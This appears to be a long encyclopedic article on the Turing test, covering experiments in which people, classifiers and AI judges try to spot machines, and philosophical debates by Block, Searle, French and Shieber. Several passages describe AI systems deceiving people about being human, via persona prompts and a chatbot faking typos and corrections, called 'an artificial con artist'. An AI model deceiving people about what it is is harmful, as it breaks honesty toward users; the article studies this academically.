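| GPT-4 | Human and GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | Human and GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | Human and GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People answered correctly about 75% of the time against GPT-4, and about 65% and 55% of the time against GPT-5. As a judge, GPT-5 came close to the highest possible score. Zhao and colleagues computed d-prime separately for each pair, from eight judgements per task, and their correction for perfect scores limits d-prime to about 2.6.

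Finding the AI and finding the human are logically the same task, since identifying one also identifies the other. Yet people did clearly better when asked to find the AI, and Turing's game gives interrogators the harder instruction, to find the human. GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer whichever it was asked to find.

To measure encoding, the researchers trained a simple classifier (a logistic regression) on twelve features of the answers, including length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. GPT-5's answers were therefore more humanlike, but they still contained most of the information about authorship, even though human judges did little better than guessing.

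The same kind of model, trained to predict the judges' choices, showed which features the judges relied on. GPT-4's answers were much longer than human ones, and judges correctly used length to tell them apart. GPT-5's answers were not much longer, but judges still treated length as a clue and made little use of GPT-5's denser punctuation and rarer typing errors. Frequent chatbot users made better use of punctuation and typing errors when looking for the AI's answer, but not when looking for the human's. Much of the decline therefore seems to come from expectations that fitted an older model, as in Finland.

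Human judges' explanations matched the features that predicted their choices moderately well, but GPT-5's explanations matched poorly. For example, GPT-5 described greater detail as a sign of AI but treated it as a sign of a human when choosing. This is some reason to give weight to the explanations people gave in Jones and Bergen's study, without assuming they are fully accurate, and to be wary of an AI judge's account of its own verdict.

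Like the caption classifier of Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, this one had labelled examples to learn from, while each person saw one pair and had no practice. The texts were also fixed, so nobody could ask a follow-up question, and the researchers had not told the models to imitate people. GPT-5 could be recognised by its punctuation and correct spelling, but the persona prompt in the San Diego games banned full stops and apostrophes. A classifier's success with plain answers might therefore not carry over to a model told to imitate a person.

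### AI systems as judges

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could identify the human witness in 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's live games. Each pair contained one conversation with the human and one with the machine. The original interrogators had been right in 54.6% of these games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 75.9%. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how probable each word is for a language model, scored 89.4% when it saw only the witnesses' messages.

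The benchmark's results agree with those of Zhao and colleagues on the main point. The transcripts of live games contained a good deal of information about who was human, but the human questioners mostly failed to use it. The AI judges did better, even though they could not ask questions. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) also found a lasting gap between human and machine text, mainly in style and emotional tone.

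The benchmark is less encouraging about language models as judges. The table compares witnesses with and without the persona prompt.

| Judge | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Original interrogators | 68.5% | 39.9% |

The two language models did only slightly better than guessing against a disguised model. GPT-5's near-perfect results on undisguised answers are therefore a poor guide to how such a judge would do in a real game. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed with the persona, but it identified ELIZA as the machine in only 59% of games, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general. They also point out that the best judges are newer than the witnesses and may have been trained on text from those models, so their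 scores could overstate their ability.

Earlier AI judges were much worse. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), Rathi, Taylor and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 transcripts of two-party games, and it was right 36.4% of the time. It judged real people to be human in only 34.8% of cases, compared with 70.9% for the best GPT-4 witness. Students who read the same transcripts were right 48.6% of the time, while the interrogators who had held the conversations were right 64.8% of the time. The interrogators may have done better because they could ask questions, but the two groups also came from different populations.

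Current AI judges do not always identify humans better than people do. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people into three-minute group chats with small open models and asked both the people and the models to identify the humans. People were 72% accurate and the models 47%, even though the models' messages were three times as long as the people's and had half as many spelling mistakes. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models judging spoken dialogues averaged 45%, compared with 73% for people, and several of the models classified nearly everything as human.

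It is unclear what an AI's success as a judge would show about the AI. Stuart Watt, who proposed an "inverted" Turing test in 1996, wanted a machine that could tell apart the witnesses that people can tell apart and would confuse those that people confuse. He took this as a sign that the machine recognises minds in the way people do. GPTZero fails Watt's test because it is more accurate than people, and it relies on word statistics, with no model of anyone's mind.

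### What indistinguishability is relative to

Whether a machine is indistinguishable from a person depends on the judge, so tests of the same model can give different results that are both valid. GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a persona, fooled most of the members of the public who questioned it, but the AI-text detector GPTZero could usually tell it from a person when given the same conversations.

A claim that a machine is indistinguishable from humans must also specify which people it is compared with and on what material. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model handled climbing slang and facts well but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. People can fail in the same way. In Finnish imitation games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country found it hard to pass as majority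 Finns. Segersven and Henttonen therefore treat the Turing test as a measure of whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social world, and they expect results to vary between social worlds.

In a stronger sense, "humanlike" means that machine and human text have the same distribution, so no judge could ever tell them apart. A single successful judge refutes this claim, as GPTZero and Zhao and colleagues' classifier have done for the models they examined. Fooling more people could not prove it, because a better judge might still succeed. The weaker claim, that a model is humanlike relative to particular judges, can also become false without any change to the model. If Segersven and Henttonen repeated their experiment after telling participants that ChatGPT writes good colloquial Finnish, the same model might well fail.

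## Can intelligence be inferred from behaviour alone?

People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do, since nobody can observe another person's thoughts. If a machine answers open questions as a person would, we have the same evidence of its intelligence as we have of a person's, and it seems inconsistent to call the person intelligent but not the machine. This is the usual argument that passing the Turing test is sufficient for intelligence, where "intelligence" means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

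The argument assumes that behaviour is our only evidence that other people think, which is open to dispute. We also know that they have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, and neither is true of a machine. But people credited each other with thoughts for thousands of years before anyone knew what the brain does, so the judgement can't depend much on anatomy.

The argument also depends on the machine behaving the same way as a human. Experiments so far support this only for fairly short conversations, many of them small talk. Trained classifiers could still find differences in punctuation and spelling, though these probably have little to do with intelligence. The narrow range of questions matters more, because a machine might chat convincingly about its day and fail at anything harder. Philosophers usually set this problem aside and ask whether a machine that could respond sensibly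 to anything would necessarily be intelligent.

### Turing's replies to his critics

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, under the extreme form of this view, one could be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine, and that another person thinks only by being that person. He noted that people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" rather than doubt every mind but their own, and he hoped that critics like Jefferson would accept his test for the same reason.

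Turing pointed out that oral examiners already use a version of the test to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it by heart. He imagined an examiner questioning a machine that has written a sonnet with the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Jefferson had dismissed artificial signs of feeling as "an easy contrivance". Turing took the phrase to mean something like a recording of someone reading a sonnet, and doubted that Jefferson would apply it to a machine that could keep giving such answers.

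Other critics listed things they said no machine would ever do, such as be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which had narrow purposes and very little storage, much as an English child might conclude that everybody speaks English. He added that explaining how a machine might do one of these things rarely impressed the critics, who thought any mechanical method "rather base".

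The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, distinguishes two questions that such critics often confuse. The practical question is whether anyone could write a program that passes a strong version of the test. The metaphysical question is whether we should credit such a program with a mind. A critic who says that no machine will ever be funny has answered only the practical question, and still has to say whether we should credit a funny machine with a mind.

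Turing's reply to Jefferson answers someone who demands certainty about other minds, but not someone who accepts that other people think and, after looking inside a particular machine, has found a reason to doubt that the machine thinks.

### Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He first improved the test so that his objection would apply to the best version of it. He removed the human judges, because they may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or accept an unintelligent one like ELIZA. He then defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible responses to any sequence of remarks or questions. The word "capacity" allows for intelligent people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid. Block granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible" without mentioning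 intelligence.

An actor can behave as if in pain without feeling any, so pain behaviour doesn't guarantee pain. But it is hard to see how something unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent, as Block's machine is meant to do.

The number of strings of sentences that people could type in an hour is finite, since people type at a limited speed and there are only so many characters. In Block's thought experiment, a very large team of programmers picks out the strings in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To keep the personality consistent, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. A machine stores all these strings. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, chooses one at random, and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings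 that begin with A, B and C, chooses one, and types its fourth sentence. It continues until the hour is up.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything the interrogator could type, including questions nobody asks, so it meets the definition. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all it does is search a list. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that exact conversation. The machine also learns nothing, even if its replies suggest otherwise, because nothing the interrogator says changes the list.

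Block argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could be intelligent in its own right, just as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents did much to produce it. He therefore rejects the objection that his reasoning would credit every program's intelligence to its programmers. He adds that the lookup machine would be just as stupid if its list had arisen by a cosmic accident, because its processing would still be so elementary.

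Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones moves second in one game and first in the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. His play looks brilliant until we learn how he does it. Withdrawing our praise doesn't change the meaning of "intelligent", because we always knew that a performance could mislead.

Block's example refutes the claim that the right behaviour guarantees intelligence, even if "behaviour" includes everything a system would say if asked. It leaves open whether machines can be intelligent, and it doesn't require them to work as people do. Block imagines Martians who talk, trade and make films as we do, but whose minds process information quite differently. He thinks that calling them unintelligent would be crude chauvinism. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible conversation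 is too simple to count as intelligence.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, so we don't have to look inside it. One obvious difference in behaviour is that the machine has nothing to say after its hour is up. Block answers that programmers could store longer strings, and that people have limits too, since no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years.

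### The size of the table

Even to cover a single message, the table would need an impossible number of entries. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^300 possible messages of 300 characters, or about 10^429. Most are gibberish. In ordinary English, each character is so predictable from the preceding text that it carries only about one bit of information, the amount in the answer to one yes-or-no question. That leaves about 2^300 plausible messages, or 2 × 10^90. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so the table would need about twenty billion entries for every atom. It would need still more to cover messages from interrogators who type random letters, a tactic that worked well in Jones and Bergen's games.

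Shorter games need smaller tables. Jones and Bergen's interrogators typically sent about four messages in five minutes. If each message had 40 characters, there would be about 2^160 plausible sequences, or 10^48, roughly one for every hundred atoms in the Earth. A typical 15-minute game, with about 11 messages, would have 10^132.

Block knew that nobody could build his machine, and estimated the number of strings for an hour's test at 10^1500. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. The claim that intelligence is the capacity for sensible conversation is about what intelligence is, so a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it.

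This answer is effective against a definition of intelligence, but Turing declined to give one. Copeland and Proudfoot argue that he needed his criterion to hold only in the actual world, where no such table exists. The lookup machine then shows that passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but it leaves open how confidently we can infer intelligence when a machine that someone could build passes.

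### Shieber's reply

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable. He argues that passing the test can still rule out such a machine if we allow a tiny chance of error and assume that the machine fits inside the universe.

In an interactive proof, one party convinces another of a claim by answering randomly chosen challenges. Suppose Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines have different structures, and Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly picks one network at random, redraws it with the dots moved around, and asks him which one it was. Given enough computing power, Peter can work out the answer if the structures differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, with a one-in-two chance of being right. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

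Shieber treats the Turing test in the same way, with conversations as the challenges. Suppose a system counts as having a general capacity for sensible conversation if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. An interrogator samples *k* of them at random. If the system lacks the capacity, the probability that it responds sensibly in more than 75% of the sample is less than e^(−*k*/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A machine that produced some good replies by typing at random would almost certainly fail to continue doing so.

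The sample also matters for storage. A machine needs little space to store replies for a few known conversations, but far more to store replies for half of all possible conversations, since each extra character of English roughly doubles the number of entries. A table with *N* bits of storage can cover conversations of only about log₂ *N* characters. Shieber puts a generous upper limit of 10^200 bits on the storage capacity of the universe, which allows about 670 characters, or less than a minute of speech. Two smaller estimates that he cites, 10^120 and 10^90 bits, reduce this to about 400 and 300 characters. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, a conversation of 4,000 characters would be too long for the table to cover.

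The limit is much lower for a real language model. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers its developers adjusted in training. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 trillion bits, enough for a complete table of conversations only 43 characters long. LLaMa therefore could not have been using Block's method in its 15-minute games.

The weak point in Shieber's argument is its assumption of random sampling. Real interrogators don't choose evenly from all possible conversations, and many stick to small talk. A program with stored replies to the most common questions could therefore avoid detection for much longer than the calculation suggests. Block proposed a hybrid machine that combines a fairly small table with ELIZA's tricks, and thought it might do as well as most people. No one has built a hybrid that does this well, and ELIZA alone does badly. Even so, a pass is better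 evidence that a program isn't relying on stored replies if the questions were hard to predict.

Shieber also warns that a transcript doesn't convince a reader the way the conversation convinced the interrogator, because the reader can't tell whether the questions were arranged in advance. He then gives a six-line program that can pass two tests at once by sending each interrogator's messages to the other, as Jones did with chess moves, so an interrogator has to know that the machine isn't passing on someone else's replies.

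Block had anticipated the proposal to add a memory limit to the definition of intelligence. He called it a capitulation, because the limit is a condition on how the machine works inside, and he had been arguing for such a condition all along. He also thought the limit would be hard to state. If it only requires the machine to stay within available memory, some version of his table might qualify. If it forbids any method whose demands grow exponentially, it might exclude people, since nobody knows that our brains avoid such methods. Shieber replies that a conversation can test the condition even though it is internal. They can both be right, since Block is discussing what intelligence is, while Shieber is discussing what we can conclude when a machine passes a long test in this universe.

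Passing a long Turing test shows that a machine isn't relying on a complete table of replies, but not that it is intelligent. Shieber says that he has answered Block's argument but that a different one might succeed. The usual argument for inferring intelligence is that a small program could hardly do so well unless it represented concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson declines to endorse this idea but finds it extremely interesting, because it would make whether a program has a mind depend on whether its size grows polynomially or exponentially.

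Aaronson instead uses the table to argue that a computer could pass the test in principle, since a finite table could pass a test of limited length. The mathematician Roger Penrose and others had argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that computers cannot reproduce human thought. Aaronson replies that anyone who thinks no program could pass has to argue that passing would take too much time or memory, and nobody is close to proving that.

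### Where the table would come from

Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the lookup table is obviously stupid. He estimates that it would need well over 10^17,000 entries to cover an hour's conversation, and asks how anyone could fill them in.

McDermott argues that the machine is not a fair contestant if people write its replies. It would plainly be cheating for an actor playing Aunt Bertha to type answers to the interrogator during the test. A vast cast of actors could instead record, in advance, a reply to every message the interrogator might send next. They could work two messages ahead, then three, and eventually a whole hour ahead, at which point they would have produced Block's table. McDermott sees no stage at which the interrogator stops talking to the actors and starts talking to a machine.

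The replies could also come from an intelligent program. McDermott supposes that a computer model of Aunt Bertha could have her thoughts, leaving aside whether it would be conscious. Compilers rewrite programs to run faster, for example by writing out the steps of a loop one after another. McDermott shows that enough such rewriting would turn the model, restricted to an hour of conversation, into a lookup table. The program's behaviour never changes, and he can find no step at which its intelligence disappears. He concludes that the table may be as intelligent as the original model.

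Both arguments resemble the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which no single grain seems to make the difference between a heap and something smaller. Many small changes can add up to a large one, so McDermott's failure to find the crucial step doesn't show that nothing was lost. A defender of Block can also reply that the thinking happened when the table was filled in, because someone had to carry out the model's computations for every possible message, and the finished table only stores the results. Even so, McDermott's argument makes Block's toaster comparison less obvious, because the comparison depends on whether we count the work that produced the table.

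### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He was attacking what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. If a man storms out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger was burned, a reader will realise that he didn't eat it, even if the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could draw such conclusions.

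Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching one set of symbols with another by shape alone. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and he follows the rules to choose which symbols to send back. Unknown to him, the papers contain stories and questions, and he is sending back answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

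Block objects to one very simple method, looking up replies in an enormous table, and a better program would escape his objection. Searle's objection applies to every program, since a person could follow any program's rules without understanding the symbols. Shieber's calculation only shows that a machine isn't using such a table, so it doesn't answer Searle.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds by having the man memorise everything and do the calculations in his head. The entire system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. If someone says that the man now contains a subsystem that does, Searle replies that it is nothing like the subsystem that understands English. The English subsystem knows that "hamburger"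 refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one only has rules about which squiggle follows which. Searle argues that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it passes the Turing test, and the dispute is about whether passing is enough.

Searle is right that his opponents cannot assume that passing the test shows understanding. But he also assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him can. That doesn't follow, because a computer can simulate a second computer that can open files the first one's own software cannot read.

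Our intuitions about what the man is doing are also hard to trust. A model the size of LLaMa needs roughly 800 billion additions and multiplications to produce one short word. At one operation a second, the man would take more than 25,000 years. Searle could say that speed makes no difference in principle, as Block says of size, but few people can clearly imagine having 405 billion numbers in their heads.

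Block doesn't accept Searle's conclusion either. He thinks some systems in which a person manipulates symbols would be intelligent, and warns that intuitions about such cases are easy to sway. Yet he ended his own paper with a similar example, a robot whose computer uses a theory of your psychology to work out what you would say, and he doubted that the robot itself would be thinking. The example matters because the robot might not need an exponentially large memory, so a longer test wouldn't expose it. Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that the claim went too far.

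### Intelligence, meaning and consciousness

Jefferson's objection is about consciousness, because he wanted the machine to feel something when it wrote its sonnet. Block's is about intelligence, and his lookup machine is supposed to lack thought and reason, whatever it might feel. Searle's is about meaning, and his main term is "intentionality", the property thoughts have of being about something.

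Someone could therefore accept that a program lacks feelings and still call it intelligent. It is harder to call it intelligent while accepting Searle's objection, since a person who reasons about hamburgers seems to need thoughts about hamburgers. Searle's room may be able to reason if reasoning only means getting from questions to good answers by a sufficiently general method. But if reasoning requires understanding what the questions are about, his objection applies to intelligence as well.

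The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes several standard replies to the argument, including the robot reply, which proposes connecting the program to cameras and limbs so that its symbols have some relation to the things they stand for. If understanding depends on such connections, a typed conversation cannot show directly whether a machine has them.

A longer conversation is even less useful for detecting consciousness. Shieber can exclude a lookup table because each extra character of conversation doubles the storage it would need, but nobody knows of a similar limit that would exclude a machine without feelings. Turing admitted that consciousness was mysterious, but didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before asking whether a machine could pass his test.

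## What a pass or a failure counts for as evidence

Block's lookup table and Searle's room are objections to the claim that passing the Turing test guarantees intelligence, but few useful tests guarantee anything. A positive medical test gives a doctor reason to think a patient is ill without proving it, and the reason is stronger if healthy people rarely test positive.

In *An analysis of the turing test*, the philosopher James Moor (1976) treated the test as a source of inductive evidence, which supports a conclusion without proving it. Moor (2001), in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, defended this reading against the common view that the test is an operational definition, on which "intelligent" would mean "able to pass". Such a definition would give us no reason to reconsider our verdict after a machine had passed, but Moor observed that we would have to reconsider it if we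 discovered that a person had been operating the machine by remote control.

### How much a pass adds

The strength of the evidence depends on how much likelier a pass is from an intelligent machine than from an unintelligent one. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and it converts the odds we gave before the test into the odds we should give afterwards:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if intelligent) / P(pass if unintelligent).

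Suppose an intelligent machine would pass a certain test with probability 0.6 and an unintelligent one with probability 0.3. A pass doubles the odds that the machine is intelligent. Someone who thought this 50% likely beforehand should move to 67%, and someone who thought it 10% likely should move only to 18%. A failure has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, so it multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and the person who began at 50% should drop to 36%.

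Suppose someone finds an easy way to pass, such as imitating a bored teenager, and unintelligent machines using it pass half the time. If intelligent machines still pass 60% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a machine is intelligent by only 1.2, which raises the first person's estimate from 50% to 55%. A pass loses value even if the machine never used the trick, unless the examiner can rule out its use. A failure also becomes less informative, since it now multiplies the odds by 0.8.

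In the games run by Jones and Bergen, the ratio between two machines' win rates varied considerably with the pair compared. GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt won about three times as often as ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, so a win was decent evidence that a witness was GPT-4.5 and not ELIZA. But GPT-4o without a persona won slightly less often than ELIZA. If an interrogator had known only that the machine was one of those two, a win would have been very weak evidence that it was ELIZA.

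Repeating the test makes a lucky pass less likely. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that an unintelligent machine might pass a single game by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that enough long games against varied and skilled opponents can make this as unlikely as we wish. If each pass independently doubled the odds that the machine is intelligent, five passes would multiply them by 32.

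Repeating the game helps less when a machine can pass with a trick that works every time. Suppose 60% of intelligent machines always pass, 30% of unintelligent machines always pass because they have the trick, and all the others always fail. The first pass doubles the odds that a machine is intelligent, but further passes don't change those odds. More games help only if some include questions the trick can't handle.

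All these probabilities are invented. To measure them, a researcher would need a collection of machines already sorted into intelligent and unintelligent, and people disagree about how to sort them. Turing never said how much a given win rate should raise our confidence. The arithmetic still helps locate disagreements, because people who are unimpressed by a pass usually think an unintelligent machine could manage one fairly easily.

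### French's seagulls

The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* describes a pass as good evidence of intelligence and a failure as poor evidence against it. This would be true of a test that nearly everything fails. If intelligent machines passed 10% of the time and unintelligent ones 0.1% of the time, a pass would multiply the odds that a machine is intelligent by 100, while a failure would lower them by only about 10%.

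Turing granted that a machine might think but fail the test because it thinks very differently from us. An intelligent being might also fail because it refuses to pretend or follows different conventions in conversation. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) accepted that anything that passed would be intelligent, but argued that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass.

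French imagines two philosophers trying to define flight on a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Moving through the air isn't enough, because a thrown pebble does that. Neither is staying aloft, because clouds and balloons do that, or having wings and feathers, because penguins have them and can't fly. The philosophers give up and devise a Seagull Test, in which they watch a real seagull and a supposed flying machine on two radar screens. If they can never tell which is which, they conclude that the machine can fly. If they can, they make no judgement about whether it flies.

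Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail this test, but so do helicopters, jet aircraft, bats, hummingbirds and perhaps even seagulls from other islands. French concludes that the philosophers' test is a test for flying like a Nordic seagull, and that Turing's is likewise a test for thinking like a human being.

French supports the analogy with what he calls subcognitive questions, which reveal the unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". An interrogator could time a sample of people on such pairs the day before the test, then give both witnesses the same task and pick as the human the one whose times are closer to the average.

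If critics call this unfair, the interrogator can instead ask for ratings from 0 to 10 of how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the name of a child's teddy bear or a glamorous film star. French thinks that most people would reject the cereal name because "Flugblogs" calls up words like "ugh" and "blob", and would accept the teddy bear's name because "Flugly" suggests "snugly", "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling. Other questions use ordinary words and ask people to rate grand pianos as wheelbarrows, pens as weapons, or dry leaves as hiding places, though no definition of a leaf mentions hiding. French's interrogator collects fifty or a hundred such ratings from a sample of people and again chooses the witness whose ratings are closer to the average.

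These associations depend partly on our bodies. A person with eyes on their knees would experience bicycles, long trousers and crowded corridors differently. French expects that their answers would eventually give them away, although nobody thinks the position of the eyes has much to do with intelligence. In a later paper, *Peeking behind the screen*, he adds that a harder test that includes physical behaviour is unnecessary, because typed questions can already detect physical differences.

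French doesn't think the rules could exclude such questions, because a test of intelligence should examine how people classify things and draw analogies, and those abilities rely on the same associations. He believes any intelligent system needs some network of associations, but not necessarily one like ours.

### Could a machine without a body answer him?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions several steps of this argument. Turing put the witnesses in another room to hide irrelevant differences, so the organisers could hide reaction times as well. The ratings may also be less uniform than French supposes. One of the entry's authors finds "Flugly" entirely unsuitable for a teddy bear, because it resembles a slang word from his college, and thinks young children might be delighted to eat a cereal called Flugblogs. Machines that learn might also acquire human associations, as children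 do.

Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried to get the associations from text. His program sent queries to the search engine AltaVista, which covered about 350 million web pages, and measured how often words appeared near each other. To rate "Flugly" as a teddy bear's name, it looked at pages containing "teddy" and "bear" and calculated the share in which "bear" came within ten words of a capitalised word beginning with "Flu". The share was 421 in 508,833 for the bear, compared with 4 in 21,682 for an accountant in a comic film and 1 in 12,216 for a glamorous actress. On a scale from 1 to 10, the program rated the name 10 for the bear, 2 for the accountant and 1 for the actress, the same order French had given.

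Turney tried each question only once, so he couldn't adjust the queries until the answers looked right. But he chose the queries, and this one doesn't test much. It would match any mention of a teddy bear called Fluffy, and it would presumably give "Flugblogs" the top rating as a bear's name too. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, a reply to Turney, reports that the program fails even on simple questions of this type because it can't take account of context or of how the concepts are related.

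Large language models learn from far more text and use much more than counts of neighbouring words. They have won three-party tests without ever having had experiences such as falling off a bicycle, and questions about human experiences were among the least effective that Jones and Bergen's interrogators asked. In the study by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, people could barely tell human word associations from machine ones. These results are incomplete evidence against French's claim that a machine without a human life would always fail. None of the interrogators had a hundred ratings from a sample of people beforehand, so French's method might still expose the models.

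French's point about failure doesn't depend on how that would turn out. If a machine failed the test only because it rated "Flugblogs" too highly as a name for a cereal, we would have learned almost nothing about its intelligence. Turney rejected French's argument about what machines could do, but agreed that the test is too strong and that an alien intellect would be bound to fail it.

### Imitation as a research goal

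A test that intelligent machines often fail may be harmless for a philosopher who counts only passes as evidence, but it is more of a problem for engineers trying to build a machine that passes. Hayes and Ford (1995) argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that the goal of imitation was damaging AI research because it rewarded the wrong work and made successful work look like failure.

A machine in the three-party test has to persuade the interrogator that its human opponent is the machine. It must therefore hide any talent that people lack and constantly monitor the impression it makes. Hayes and Ford called such a machine "an artificial con artist". One Loebner Prize winner deliberately mistyped words, then backspaced and corrected them at the speed of a human typist. This took some ingenuity, but it would not be a useful feature in a word processor.

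Hayes and Ford complained that critics called specialised programs brittle for working only in their intended field, a limit people accept in a lawnmower. Camera and car makers were using techniques from AI research without calling them AI, partly because the products were nothing like people.

Hayes and Ford compared artificial intelligence with early aviation. Inventors who didn't understand flight sensibly copied birds, since they couldn't know which parts mattered. The Wright brothers instead treated lift, stability and control as separate problems and solved them with devices that no bird has. Experiments with artificial wings led to the idea of the airfoil, and people could recognise one in a gull's wing only after that. Hayes and Ford expected general principles of cognition to emerge in a similar way, from machines not designed to resemble people.

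The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that making artificial people shouldn't be the one central aim of AI research, but finds no reason to think Turing wanted it to be. Building a machine that can pass might still be one long-term goal among others. Even if imitation is a poor final aim, it has been a productive method. Developers trained language models to continue human text, which is a kind of imitation, and got systems useful for much else.

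The worry about aims has outlasted the test's use as a benchmark. In a 2026 *Science* article, summarised in CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that the focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussion of general AI and superintelligence. They recommend asking whether a system's particular strengths and weaknesses suit a given role, whether people who work with it keep their own skills, and whether its use benefits society.

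### Models that fail until someone tells them how to behave

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed Jones and Bergen's test with the persona prompt but did not pass reliably without it. The prompt did not change the models' weights, so even in the games they lost, the models had the ability to hold a convincing conversation. It would have been wrong to conclude from those games alone that the models couldn't converse like a person.

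This case is milder than French's, since the models didn't lack human associations. They had learned to write like helpful assistants and kept doing so when the game required them to write differently. Similarly, a person who always speaks formally may fail to pass as a teenager without being any less intelligent.

Jones and Bergen still consider the failures significant. Even the prompt without a persona stated the goal of the game, and a capable player should work out from that goal that long, polished answers look suspicious. Anticipating what another person expects is a useful ability in its own right. On this view, the models lacked that ability, and the researchers supplied it by writing the persona prompt.

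That seems right, but it is a more specific conclusion than "the model is not intelligent". The human witnesses also didn't need this ability, because they could seem human by answering honestly. Models may be getting better at it. When ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own prompt for the Finnish experiment, it at least identified the right sort of behaviour without a researcher's help.

### What commentators made of the passes

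Some researchers had dismissed the test before any model passed the three-party version. In *Beyond Turing*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that people have taken the idea "too literally", since Turing proposed the game as a way to think about machine intelligence rather than as a well-defined test. François Chollet objects in the same article that the test has no exact goal and is "about deceiving people into believing they're talking to a human". Both criticisms apply whether or not a machine passes. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, observes that reports of passes have had relatively little effect, even though virtually every AI textbook treats the test as important.

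In February 2026 four scholars at the University of California San Diego gave the passes a more positive role. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, argued that current language models already have general intelligence. (One of the four is the linguist Leon Bergen, who is not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing-test experiments.)

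They rest their case on more than the Turing test. Erika Johnson explains in an article for their university that they consider increasingly demanding levels of evidence, much as we do when judging people. The lowest, "Turing-test" level covers adequate conversation and basic literacy. The expert level requires gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. The four conclude that leading models meet the lower two levels, and that the highest can't be necessary because few people meet it. They also reject the idea that intelligence requires a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

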